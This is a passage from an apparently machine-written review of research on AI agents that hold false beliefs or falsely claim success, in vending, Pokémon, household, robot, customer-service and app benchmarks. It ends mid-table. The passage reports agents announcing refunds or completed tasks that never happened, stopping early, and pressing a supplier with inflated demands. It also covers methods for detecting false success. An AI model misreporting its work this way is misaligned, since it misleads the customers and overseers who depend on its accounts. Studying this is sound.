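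Newer models can also bring beliefs about the test from their training. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the Vending-Bench paper during a run. The model correctly remembered that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It also suspected that a supplier's collapse was a set-up and that customer complaints were test questions, which was partly right because the test does include such problems. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and ranked 12th, but the report does not establish that its suspicions caused the low ranking.

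### Goals and summaries in a Pokémon game

In Pokémon Blue, a player explores a world, trains creatures for battles and must meet many conditions to finish the game. On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began live-streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing it. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), Google's technical report on its models, describes the agent and two of its runs.

The agent reads a screenshot and a text description taken from the game's memory, then chooses buttons to press. Its instructions are to beat the game. It keeps three main goals (primary, secondary and tertiary) and further goals for things like exploration and backup plans. It can change these goals at any time.

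Every 100 turns, the system replaces the recent actions with a summary, which stays in the agent's context. It compresses these summaries again every 1,000 turns. A separate program records each map tile the agent has explored, along with the tile's type and number of visits. The agent therefore has an exact record of the terrain but relies on model-written summaries for its progress and plans.

A second instance of the model, Guidance Gemini, reviews the agent's play every 25 turns and tries to point out hallucinations. It reads the same context as the agent, so it can't check a false statement there against an independent source. *Gemini 2.5* lists this reviewer as one of the causes of the agent's fixations, along with the way the agent set its goals.

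### The search for the TEA

At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In FireRed and LeafGreen, remakes of Red and Blue, the guard wants an item called TEA instead. TEA does not exist in Pokémon Blue, but Gemini decided at several points that it needed the item and spent many hours trying to find it or hand it over.

The false belief came from pretraining, when a model learns from a large collection of text. The model had learned a true fact about the remakes and applied it to the wrong game. The belief was an invented requirement rather than an invented event. It added an impossible subgoal to the task, but the agent did not record that it had received the TEA.

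Pretraining can also put true information into an agent's notes too early. In the personal blog post *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze describes how Claude Fable 5, playing FireRed, wrote down an item called "Oak's Parcel" 141 turns before the game showed it. The entry was true of the game but didn't match what the agent had seen so far.

A failed search also does little to refute a belief that an item exists. Suppose that the agent starts with probability $p$ that the TEA exists in one of $n$ equally likely places. After it has searched $k$ of them without success, the probability should be

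$$\Pr(\text{exists}) = \frac{p\,(1-k/n)}{p\,(1-k/n)+1-p}$$

With invented values of $p=0.95$ and $n=50$, the probability is still 90% after 25 searches and 66% after 45. Even an agent that reasoned perfectly from this starting point would keep looking for a long time. Giving the guard an ordinary drink would be a better test, but an agent convinced that only TEA works has little reason to try it.

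The false delivery in Vending-Bench was easier to test. One look at the storage would have shown whether the goods were there.

### Context poisoning

*Gemini 2.5* uses the term "context poisoning" for the spread of false statements about the game through many parts of the agent's context, especially its goals and summaries. These statements can take a very long time to undo. The agent may keep pursuing an impossible or irrelevant goal and repeat the same false statement, as with the claim about the pot in ScienceWorld.

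One example was a plan to enter and leave a house to try to get a guard outside to move. Another was the "black-out" strategy, in which the agent deliberately let all its Pokémon faint instead of walking out of an area. When all the Pokémon faint, the game returns the player to the nearest Pokémon Center, a place for healing, and takes half of the player's money.

The memory design may help explain why correction took so long. Before the compression at turn 1,000, a false statement could appear in several successive summaries and in the goals. If the agent corrected only the newest summary, the older ones would still contain the error. A later model call would then have to choose between the two versions, and might write the false one into the compressed summary. *Gemini 2.5* does not report how often this happened or how many turns a typical correction took.

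Writers on agent design soon adopted the term. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (dbreunig, 2025) describes a hallucination like the TEA entering the goals list and the model then fixating on it. The TEA could plausibly have passed from pretraining into memory this way. But *Gemini 2.5* does not include the agent's goals or summaries from its search for the TEA, so readers cannot check when the item entered them or how long it stayed.

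### Two completion times

The agent finished the first run on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours. It began the second on 22 May and finished in 406.5 hours, half the time. For the second run, the prompt told the model to play like a first-time player and not to rely on anything it already knew about the game's events, where items are or where Pokémon appear.

The change seems to have partly worked, since the second run avoided several hallucinations from other games. But it may also have prevented the model from using correct knowledge. *Gemini 2.5* suggests that this hurt performance at a few critical points.

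The prompt cannot receive credit for the whole 406.5-hour saving, because other things changed too:

- The second run used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- Zhang was still building the system during the first run, whereas the second run had the finished tools from the start. One tool, for puzzles that involve pushing boulders, arrived only after the agent had struggled with them near the end of the game.
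- Zhang intervened occasionally in the first run, as the developer's own page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), acknowledges. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue* mentions limits on items for escaping from dungeons and fixes for glitches.
- The second run included the Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional dungeon that the agent had skipped in the first run. This would have made the second run slower.

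The agent's results in the Safari Zone, an area that limits the player to 500 steps per visit, also suggest that the other changes mattered. The agent needed 17 attempts to collect the required items there in the first run and five in the second, even though its new instructions were to disregard item locations. Better tools, a better model or luck could explain the drop more easily than the prompt could. To isolate the prompt's effect, a researcher would have to run the same model and tools several times with the prompt and several times without it.

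### Why one agent gave up and the other went on

The outcomes most likely differed because the false beliefs implied different next steps. Sonnet believed the business had closed, so it had nothing left to do, while Gemini believed the guard wanted TEA and that it had to find some. An agent that believes its task is over or impossible has no reason to act, but one that believes a condition is missing still has something to try.

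The systems around the agents reinforced this difference. Vending-Bench has a real rule for ending a run early, which Sonnet misremembered as a deadline it was about to miss. The Pokémon agent had no comparable deadline, and its goals gave it an unfinished task to work on. It could therefore keep a false goal for hours without doubting that it should continue playing.

Another Vending-Bench run supports this explanation, because a mistake about a delivery led to fixation rather than early stopping. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before its goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods did arrive, but Haiku did not check again. It emailed the supplier every day, shortening its legal deadlines from 30 days to one second, and at one point demanded $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order. Haiku's business was also failing, but its false belief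 left it with a refund to pursue, and it continued until the daily fees used up its money.

These are striking runs from different models, so they cannot establish the cause. A controlled test would copy the agent's memory at one point in a run and add a different false statement to each copy, such as that the business has closed or that the supplier owes a refund. If the explanation is right, the first statement should produce more refusals and the second more repeated demands.

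The two outcomes also call for different safeguards. Telling an agent to continue can help if it has given up, though not reliably. In message 245 of its Vending-Bench run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed. The software kept prompting it, and by message 1,081 it had noticed that the email announcing its goods was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It then stocked the machine and made some sales. Sonnet received the same prompts and did not recover. For an agent fixated on TEA, a prompt to continue would only prolong the search. A more useful safeguard would require the agent to cite the observation behind its current goal or its decision to stop. The Gemini agent playing Pokémon Blue could not have cited one from the game, and Sonnet would have needed to check its storage again.

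## Household agents that report success before making progress

Sonnet gave up on its vending business only after a series of wrong conclusions, but agents in simulated houses often stop much sooner and report success. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this with VIGIL, a test that gives agents separate scores for doing a task and for reporting the result correctly. For each of the ten models they examined most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came before the agent had made any measurable progress. The agents had no memory summary, so these results concern the decision to stop, not how a false entry gets into a summary.

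### Scoring the work and the report separately

VIGIL contains 1,000 tasks. Half of them test a single skill: clicking on a named object, moving to within 1.5 metres of one, finding one that is out of view, or reporting whether something is open or switched on. The other half combine skills, such as finding an appliance and then turning it on. The agent has between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the type of task.

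At each step, the agent receives one colour image from its own viewpoint, but no map and no signal that its last action worked. Its memory is up to 20 turns of its own dialogue, which can include a short thought with each action. The dialogue contains no earlier images, so the agent's words are its only record of what they showed. A false sentence such as "I opened the fridge" could mislead the agent much as a false summary entry would, although the agent can look at the fridge again.

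The agent ends a task by submitting a report with a status, such as "success", "fail" or "closed", and a brief justification. A program compares the status with the simulator's true state. Each task then receives two scores of 0 or 1:

$$W = 1 \text{ if the final state meets the goal}$$

$$B = 1 \text{ if } W = 1 \text{ and the agent ended with a correct report}$$

If the agent runs out of steps without reporting, $B$ is 0 even if it did the task. An agent that fails and reports "fail" gets 0 on both scores.

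In one task, the agent had to report whether a microwave was open. The microwave was closed and in view from the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that it was closed, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported that it was open. Claude Sonnet 4 turned away from the microwave and then correctly reported "closed", but it received no credit because the microwave was not in view at the end. A memory entry can similarly be true without being supported by evidence.

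### Equal work, unequal scores

Doubao-Seed-1.8 completed 404 of 1,000 tasks, and InternVL3.5-38B completed 399. When a correct report was also required, their scores fell to 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL lost credit for 225 tasks it had completed, and in 201 of these it never submitted a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how scores would have changed if every run had ended with a report of "success". InternVL's score would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%. Doubao's would have fallen from 37.1% to 28.6%, partly because "success" is the wrong answer to a question about whether a microwave is open.

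Doubao scored higher than InternVL but falsely claimed success in more tasks, 353 compared with 49. The table compares six of the models. "Reported when done" is the percentage of finished tasks that ended with any report, and "Reported when not done" is the same percentage for unfinished tasks. The other figures are percentages of all tasks.

| Model | Done ($W$) | Done and correctly reported ($B$) | Reported when done | Reported when not done | False claims of success |
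|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | 99.3 | 57.4 | 22.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 95.8 | 61.1 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 98.6 | 85.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2 | 18.9 | 57.7 | 42.1 | 15.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | 49.6 | 14.1 | 4.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 tended to submit false reports. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as likely to submit a report when it had not done the task as when it had. InternVL and Qwen3-VL-32B tended to run out of steps without submitting a report, a failure similar to the late stopping that followed compaction in AppWorld.

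Doubao and InternVL were each about 35 percentage points more likely to report success when the task was done than when it was not. Much of the gap between their scores may therefore come from Doubao reporting success more readily, rather than from better judgement about whether it had finished.

When Qwen3-VL-32B reasoned in writing, the number of finished tasks it failed to report fell from 166 to 21, but its false claims of success rose from 153 to 260. It also finished fewer tasks, although it correctly reported more of them.

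Some false reports may come from confusion about the labels. GPT-5.4 submitted a false report in 54.0% of tasks, but only 30.2% of tasks ended in a false claim of success, so the rest of its false reports gave a different wrong status. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robotics, scored zero on the questions about an object's state because it answered only "success" or "fail". None of these models is the latest from its developer, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025.

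### Reports at zero progress

Agents that correctly reported success did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal, depending on the model. The averages exclude agents that reached the goal but never reported it.

Chen and colleagues examined when false claims of success occurred using a progress score between 0 and 1, which rises when the agent gets closer to its target or changes a relevant object. Claude Sonnet 4 made 650 false claims, 88% of them at a score of exactly zero. Qwen3-VL-32B with reasoning had the lowest share at zero, 65%. Most of the remaining false claims followed partial progress, such as approaching the right object, and very few came when the task was nearly done.

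An agent can act and still make no progress. If it has to click on an egg and clicks on something else, its progress presumably stays at zero. In a task to open a fridge, Gemini opened the door and then reported success. The other models shown in that example submitted wrong reports, some after failed attempts to open the door. An agent that mistakes such an attempt for a success has invented an event, even if only in its final report.

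The timing is hard to explain by a slow build-up of false entries. As an invented example, suppose that a task has three subgoals and that the agent falsely believes each one done with probability $f$, independently of the others. It completes the rest and then reports success. The share of its false claims that come at zero progress is

$$\frac{f^3}{1-(1-f)^3}$$

With $f = 0.1$, only 0.4% of false claims would come at zero progress. Even with $f = 0.5$, the share would be 14%, far below the 65–88% that Chen and colleagues found.

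When a task has only one subgoal, however, any false claim of success comes before the agent has made any progress. Many VIGIL tasks have only one condition, so a single invented success could explain an immediate stop. One false belief may also lead to another. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it has picked up a cup may then believe it has put the cup away. Breaking down the timing by task type would help separate these possibilities, but the paper reports only totals for each model.

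Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why agents report success at zero progress. The agent may misjudge the state of the task, or it may report success as a default way to end the task, whatever its state. The second explanation doesn't require a false belief, but it leaves open why the agent would choose "success" when "fail" is also available. Perhaps training has made "success" the usual way to finish.

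Warnings in the prompt made little difference. The standard prompt warns that seeing an object, being near it or attempting an action is not enough to report success. When the researchers tested 20 open models without this warning and a similar one, the share of tasks both completed and correctly reported changed by at most 4.8 percentage points. They did not run this test on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4, two of the models most prone to false reports.

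### Feedback about failed actions

An agent that keeps bumping into furniture may run out of steps before it can finish or report. To test whether this explained the reporting failures, Chen and colleagues added two signals after each action. One showed that the agent was too far from an object to use it, and the other that something blocked its path. Neither showed whether the task was complete. The table shows the change in percentage points for six models.

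| Model | Done | Done and correctly reported | False reports | No report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | −3.6 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

The signals helped the first three models most. The researchers' explanation is that these models already tended to report when they reached the goal, so reaching it more often also produced more correct reports. InternVL ran into a blocked path 7.4 times per task instead of 11.9, but it finished no more tasks and still rarely reported. GPT-5.4 still submitted false reports in about half of its tasks.

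Claude Sonnet 4 took 10.8 steps on average instead of 6.8 and made far fewer false reports. Its score barely rose, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that correct reports did not replace the false ones. But the increases in correctly reported successes and in runs without a report account for only 9.4 points of the 23-point drop in false reports. Some of the rest may be accurate reports of failure, a real improvement that would not raise $B$.

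The experiment also does not show what would happen if the agent received direct confirmation that an action had worked, because both signals indicate only obstacles. Confirming each action might still not be enough. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested robot agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and found that checking individual actions did not guarantee that the task was complete. The agents often declared success even though the failure was observable.

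### Success claims by newer robot agents

Newer models also falsely claim success, at widely differing rates. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot by calling tools and writing short programs. The 25 tasks included stacking bowls, hanging up a mug and putting bread in a skillet. Unlike the agents in VIGIL, these agents received measurements of the robot's position and its contact with objects, along with a result for each movement.

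An agent ends an attempt by calling "done" and stating whether it succeeded. A hidden program checks the outcome, but the agent never sees the result. The table counts attempts made by three combinations of model and harness, the software that runs the model and manages its history. Each combination attempted every task three times.

| Outcome | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, shared harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
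|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Succeeded and claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Failed | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Failed and admitted it | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed but claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed without a claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts. Opus 5 did so in 34.2% with the shared harness and 26.8% with Claude Code. Opus 5's rate was lower with Claude Code only because more of those attempts hit a time or tool limit before the agent made any claim. Among failed attempts that ended with a claim, Opus 5 was wrong 48% of the time with either harness (13 of 27 and 11 of 23), compared with 18% for Astra (3 of 17). These percentages are rough because there were so few attempts.

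A false memory summary cannot explain the 13 false claims that Opus 5 made with the shared harness, because no model writes summaries in that harness. When the history becomes too long, the harness keeps the eight most recent messages and tool results and uses fixed rules to shorten the older ones to brief records. The agents must have misjudged the outcome from the images, measurements and recent messages, or claimed success without judging it.

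One possible cause is that an agent mistakes a completed movement for a completed task. Lyu and colleagues found attempts that failed even though the robot had carried out its movements successfully. For example, the arm can reach the right place above the skillet but still be holding the bread, which the task requires it to release. But they did not trace the false claims to this mistake.

Other robot tests use different denominators, so their rates are not directly comparable. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports false claims of success on 24% of attempted subtasks for GPT-6 Astra and 39% for Claude Opus 5. These agents used compaction, but the paper does not establish whether any false claim began in a summary. Misunderstanding the scene was the final problem in only 2% to 6% of attempted subtasks. More often, the agent chose a poor way to handle an object or moved it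 imprecisely. An agent may therefore understand the task and still fail to notice that a part is slightly out of place.

*ICLWorld* (2026) distinguishes false claims of success from giving up. When GPT-6 Astra failed a robot task, it gave up in 76% of cases and declared the task done in the other 24%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 55% and 45%. Claude Opus 5.5 was among the models that more often declared an unfinished task done, which the paper attributes to misjudging the final state in the camera images.

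An agent can also give up too early while honestly reporting that it failed. In one run, Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a set order. It began with the right block, but the block did not settle into place. After trying several times to grip it again, Astra reported that it could not correct the position and stopped, though another approach might still have worked.

As in the text games, the effect of a false claim also depends on who can end the run. In *RobotWorld* (2026), Kimi K3 declared a block-sweeping task complete at step 861, but the simulation continued to its limit of 1,000 steps. The agent spent 69 of its remaining commands changing the height of its empty arm, and the blocks remained unswept. It could have used the extra steps to correct its mistake, but it had already treated the work as finished.

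### When correct information does not guide the action

An agent can make a false report even when it has the right information. Mouseli and Moayedi's small models moved files that an accurate table listed as locked. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in a simpler setting in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, running gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. It saw the whole grid as text at every step and had no history to remember.

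In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the researchers asked the model separately about the neighbouring cells. Each time, it correctly answered that the chosen direction was blocked. But the separate question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not used in the original decision. The researchers also selected these cases because the agent had failed, so the cases do not show how common the problem is.

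To measure such mismatches across 3,194 decisions, Okcu and colleagues trained small classifiers to estimate the agent's position, and whether it had the key and the door was open, from the model's internal activity. They treated these estimates as its beliefs. From its choices, they inferred a value $g$ for each state. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, the belief-action gap is

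$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_s[g(T(s,a'))] - \mathbb{E}_s[g(T(s,a))]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_s$ weights each possible state by its estimated probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is 90% likely to be in one cell and 10% likely to be in another. Moving up is worth 2 from the first cell and 0 from the second, while moving right is worth 1 from the first and 3 from the second. On average, moving up is worth 1.8 and moving right 1.2, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.6. An agent that knew its position could average 2.1, which is 0.3 more than the best average it can get without knowing.

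Reasoning reduced the average gap between the agent's actions and its estimated beliefs from 0.467 to 0.268. But those beliefs became less precise, and the estimated loss due to uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The gap measure is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 45.2% of the agent's actions in new states after reasoning, and 29.2% without it. Some of the apparent gap may come from errors in those values.

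Questioning the model during its reasoning gave more direct evidence. The researchers tracked which move it favoured as it reasoned and asked six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. In 161 cases, the model switched from a best move to a worse one. In 66 of these, all six answers stayed correct, so a mistake about those facts does not explain the switch.

The text of the reasoning had a much stronger effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if the action it would otherwise have taken had a probability below 70%. Even when that probability was at least 95%, the model switched 62.5% of the time. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. A false sentence the agent wrote itself could plausibly have a similar effect, even when the agent can see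 the correct state.

This agent could only move in four directions and had no stop action, so the study does not show that agents report success despite having evidence of failure. Researchers could use the same method to test for this in VIGIL by pausing a run just before a false report and asking the model, in a separate call, whether the fridge is open. If it answered "yes", the false report would come from misjudging the scene. If it answered "no" and still reported success when the run resumed, a more accurate memory would probably not have prevented the early stop.

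## Claims of completion in customer-service and app tasks

In a simulated airline task, an agent told a customer that it had updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database had no record of either. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) opens with this example and examines false success in 9,876 customer-service runs and 1,879 app-task runs. In airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failed runs ended with an apparent claim of success. The study compares agents' reports with outcomes, so it does not establish what the agents believed or whether a faulty memory misled them. A later experiment in which researchers edited agents' histories comes closer to answering these questions.

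### Labelling the runs

The customer-service runs come from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe in *τ²-Bench*. In each run, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model, uses tools to look up and change records, and has to follow the company's rules. A program checks the outcome, for example by comparing the final database with the correct one. Advani collected runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs.

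The program determines only whether a run failed, so Advani used search patterns to classify the agent's last message. One set of patterns finds claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set". The other finds admissions of failure and hand-offs, such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human". A failed run counts as a false success if its last message matches only the first set and as an honest failure if it matches only the second. All other failed runs are labeled ambiguous.

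Human labels agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs that excluded ambiguous ones. But the patterns do not check whether the agent's specific claim is true. If an agent cancels an order and truthfully says so, but does not issue the required refund, the run still counts as a false success.

Some of the failures may also come from faulty tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that audits found problems with tasks and scoring in the original τ-bench. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a later release of τ²-bench included more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks. If the leaderboard runs used the older tasks, some agents that were marked as failing may have done what the customer wanted.

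The app-task runs come from AppWorld, the simulated set of everyday apps. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so identifying a claim of completion doesn't require text patterns. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail".

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
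| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld, explicit status only | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | None |

These are shares of failed runs. The agents completed most customer-service tasks, so false successes made up only 6.2% of all 9,876 runs.

The AppWorld rate is weak evidence about current agents because it comes from older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). It also excludes 1,042 runs of the same two designs that stopped without a status. If those count as failures, the share of false successes drops to about 49%. Even so, a status of "success" was unreliable, since about 71% of the 2,014 runs that ended with one had failed.

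The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model. In the customer-service tasks, it was 13% for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, about 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In AppWorld, it ranged from 67% for LLaMA-3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder.

False claims of success made up a larger share of failures on AppWorld's easiest tasks (88.2%) than on its hardest (70.1%). On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. Many of the false claims came after an agent had read data but changed nothing.

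### Why a false claim does not prove a false belief

An agent might report a refund it never issued for at least three reasons. It may misremember, for instance because its memory summary wrongly records the refund as issued. It may assume the refund went through because it tried to issue it, overlooking the error that came back. Or it may write the sort of message that usually closes a customer-service conversation, without any belief about the refund. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem with false reports from household agents.

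The agent may also use a different standard for what counts as complete. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which collected 1,244 agent failures and grouped them by cause, lists agents that treated a transfer to a human as completion. It also lists agents that planned an action and never carried it out. A later summary could falsely record the planned action as done, but the agent could also forget to act.

Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking argued in its written reasoning that the requested action should have worked, instead of checking whether it had. The model seems to have inferred that the action succeeded, but reasoning may also justify a decision the model has already made. In the grid game that Okcu and colleagues studied, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning.

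One way to separate claims from beliefs is to change the reporting conditions while keeping the task the same. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) did this with nine models on scripted scheduling and customer-support tasks. Each model had to label its reply with the stage the task had reached. When one step was still undone, the models falsely labeled 6.2% of replies "completed". After the researchers removed the tool for that step and assigned the step to another system, the share rose to 64.4%, even though the step was still undone.

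Some models may have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves, so the researchers do not treat the increase as direct evidence of a false belief about the world. In another test, they repeated the question after 820 false reports of completion, and every answer was again "completed". These reports were therefore not random slips, but the models could have misread the label the same way both times.

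Researchers can also control the evidence the agent receives. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, made tools fail in different ways. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. An agent that overlooks a wrong value may make a false report without knowing it is false. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) rules out this explanation by making a failed step visible to the agent in each of its 100 tasks. Some of the prompts press the agent to conceal the failure.

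A log would help narrow down the cause of the airline refund claim. If it contains no refund request, the agent cannot have inferred success from having tried. Researchers could also ask the model separately whether a refund exists, as in the test suggested for VIGIL, to see whether it announces one even when it answers no. To test for a memory error, they could delete the refund entry from the agent's summary and see whether the claim disappears. The AppWorld agents made their false claims in a database field, so polite closing phrases cannot be the whole explanation.

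### Detecting false success from the log

Checking the database is the most reliable way to detect a false success, but a company may not have a program that can determine the correct outcome for every request. Some companies have a language model read the log and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts, and also trained simple classifiers based only on which words and word pairs a log contains.

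The scores below are AUROC values, which give the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Detector for customer-service runs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5, without the closing message) | 0.640 |
| The same judge, with the full log and the task's official solution | 0.632 |
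| Word classifier, on tasks not used in training | 0.849 |
| Word classifier, on a model not used in training | 0.904 |
| Word classifier, trained on airline and tested on retail, or the reverse | 0.696 |
| The same, after adding 100 examples of each kind from the new domain | 0.827 |

The classifiers transfer well to new models but poorly to new kinds of business, because they depend on each domain's vocabulary. They also lose accuracy over time. Classifiers trained on 2024 runs from the original τ-bench scored at most 0.73 on the newer runs.

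Advani attributes the judges' poor results to confident language that misleads them. Among failed runs, they consistently rated those with confident claims as more complete than those with honest admissions. But removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640, so the judges also missed evidence in the rest of the log, such as a change that the agent never made.

The AppWorld comparison is less convincing because the classifier and the judges had different tasks. The best judge scored 0.537 and the best classifier 0.953, but every run in this test had failed. The classifier learned to separate false successes from honest failures. The judges had to say whether the agent completed the task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

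Advani also reports how many false successes each method would catch if people reviewed the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs. The figures are 72% for a classifier and 13% for the best judge. These come from samples with different shares of false successes, as the reported precision (the share of flagged runs that really are false successes) reveals:

$$\text{share of false successes} = \frac{\text{share flagged} \times \text{precision}}{\text{share caught}}$$

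With a precision of 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, the shares of runs that are false successes are about 7% and 45%, respectively. When 45% of runs are false successes, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of them, even with a perfect judge. The comparison therefore exaggerates the classifier's advantage. The AUROC scores do not have this problem because they do not depend on how common false successes are.

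### When the customer can check

In the airline and retail tasks, the customer has no tools and has to rely on what the agent reports, but in the telecom tasks, the customer has a simulated phone and 30 tools for inspecting it and changing its settings. If the agent wrongly announces that mobile data works, the customer can look at the phone and object. Advani suggests that this check may explain why only 3% of telecom failures were false successes, but treats this as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one such domain and the 3% represents just 15 runs.

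The telecom tasks differ in other ways. A program assembles them from small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode, and scores them by whether the service works at the end. Barres and colleagues report that the simulated customer made errors in 16% of telecom conversations and 40% of retail ones, so customers may have caused more of the retail failures. The known corrections to tasks are all in airline and retail.

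Advani's search patterns contain words such as "refund" and "reservation", so they could miss a claim like "your data is working again". This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the rate would be 21%, less than half the airline rate.

Telecom tasks can also run without a customer. The agent then controls the phone itself and ends the task by calling a function named "done". Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 such tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored zero on 30. In one run, an agent called "done" when the connection ran at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. Agents therefore do sometimes stop early in telecom tasks when no customer can object. The zero scores do not measure how often this happens, since an agent can also fail a task by taking a wrong action.

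With a customer present, GPT-6 Astra made the opposite mistake. It never labelled an unfinished task as complete, but it labelled finished tasks as complete only 48.1% of the time. In 42 of the finished tasks, the customer had not yet said that the problem was solved, and Astra reported completion in none of them. It may have been waiting for confirmation, though the researchers identified confirmations only by keywords. To test the second check directly, researchers could give agents the same telecom tasks with a customer who can inspect the phone and with one who cannot.

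### Correcting the history but not the world

The software that manages an agent's history could remove a mistake from it or replace the mistake with the correct action, but the mistake's effects would remain in the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the results of such edits in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and uses tools to find the right entry for each slot. The researchers took 319 saved moments from runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They restored each moment exactly, changed only the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue for up to 24 steps. They scored each run on the next three slots that still needed work, which usually included the one with the wrong value. The score is the share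 of those slots that had correct entries at the end.

| History given to the agent | Correct slots |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| With a note that contains no information | 50.6% |
| With a truthful note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

Both the truthful note and the rewritten history contain the correct value. In the rewritten history, though, entering that value is an invented event, because the grid still holds the wrong one. The researchers compared each edit with its own control and took the difference, in percentage points:

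$$(65.8 - 50.6) - (43.7 - 50.1) = 21.6$$

An agent has little reason to return to a slot that its memory summary lists as done, but only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost came from that slot. The other 4.1 came from other slots, and the researchers have no explanation for that loss.

Besides being true, the truthful note also had the advantages of appearing at the end of the history as a message from the user and giving the correct value. In a separate test, a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect. Software that manages a real agent's history will often not have the correct value, so it may not achieve the same improvement.

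In the second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents on 65 AppWorld tasks just after their first successful change to an app's data, such as creating a draft email. They either kept the app's success message in the history or replaced it with an error message. Independently, they either kept the change in the database or undid it. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed.

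| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
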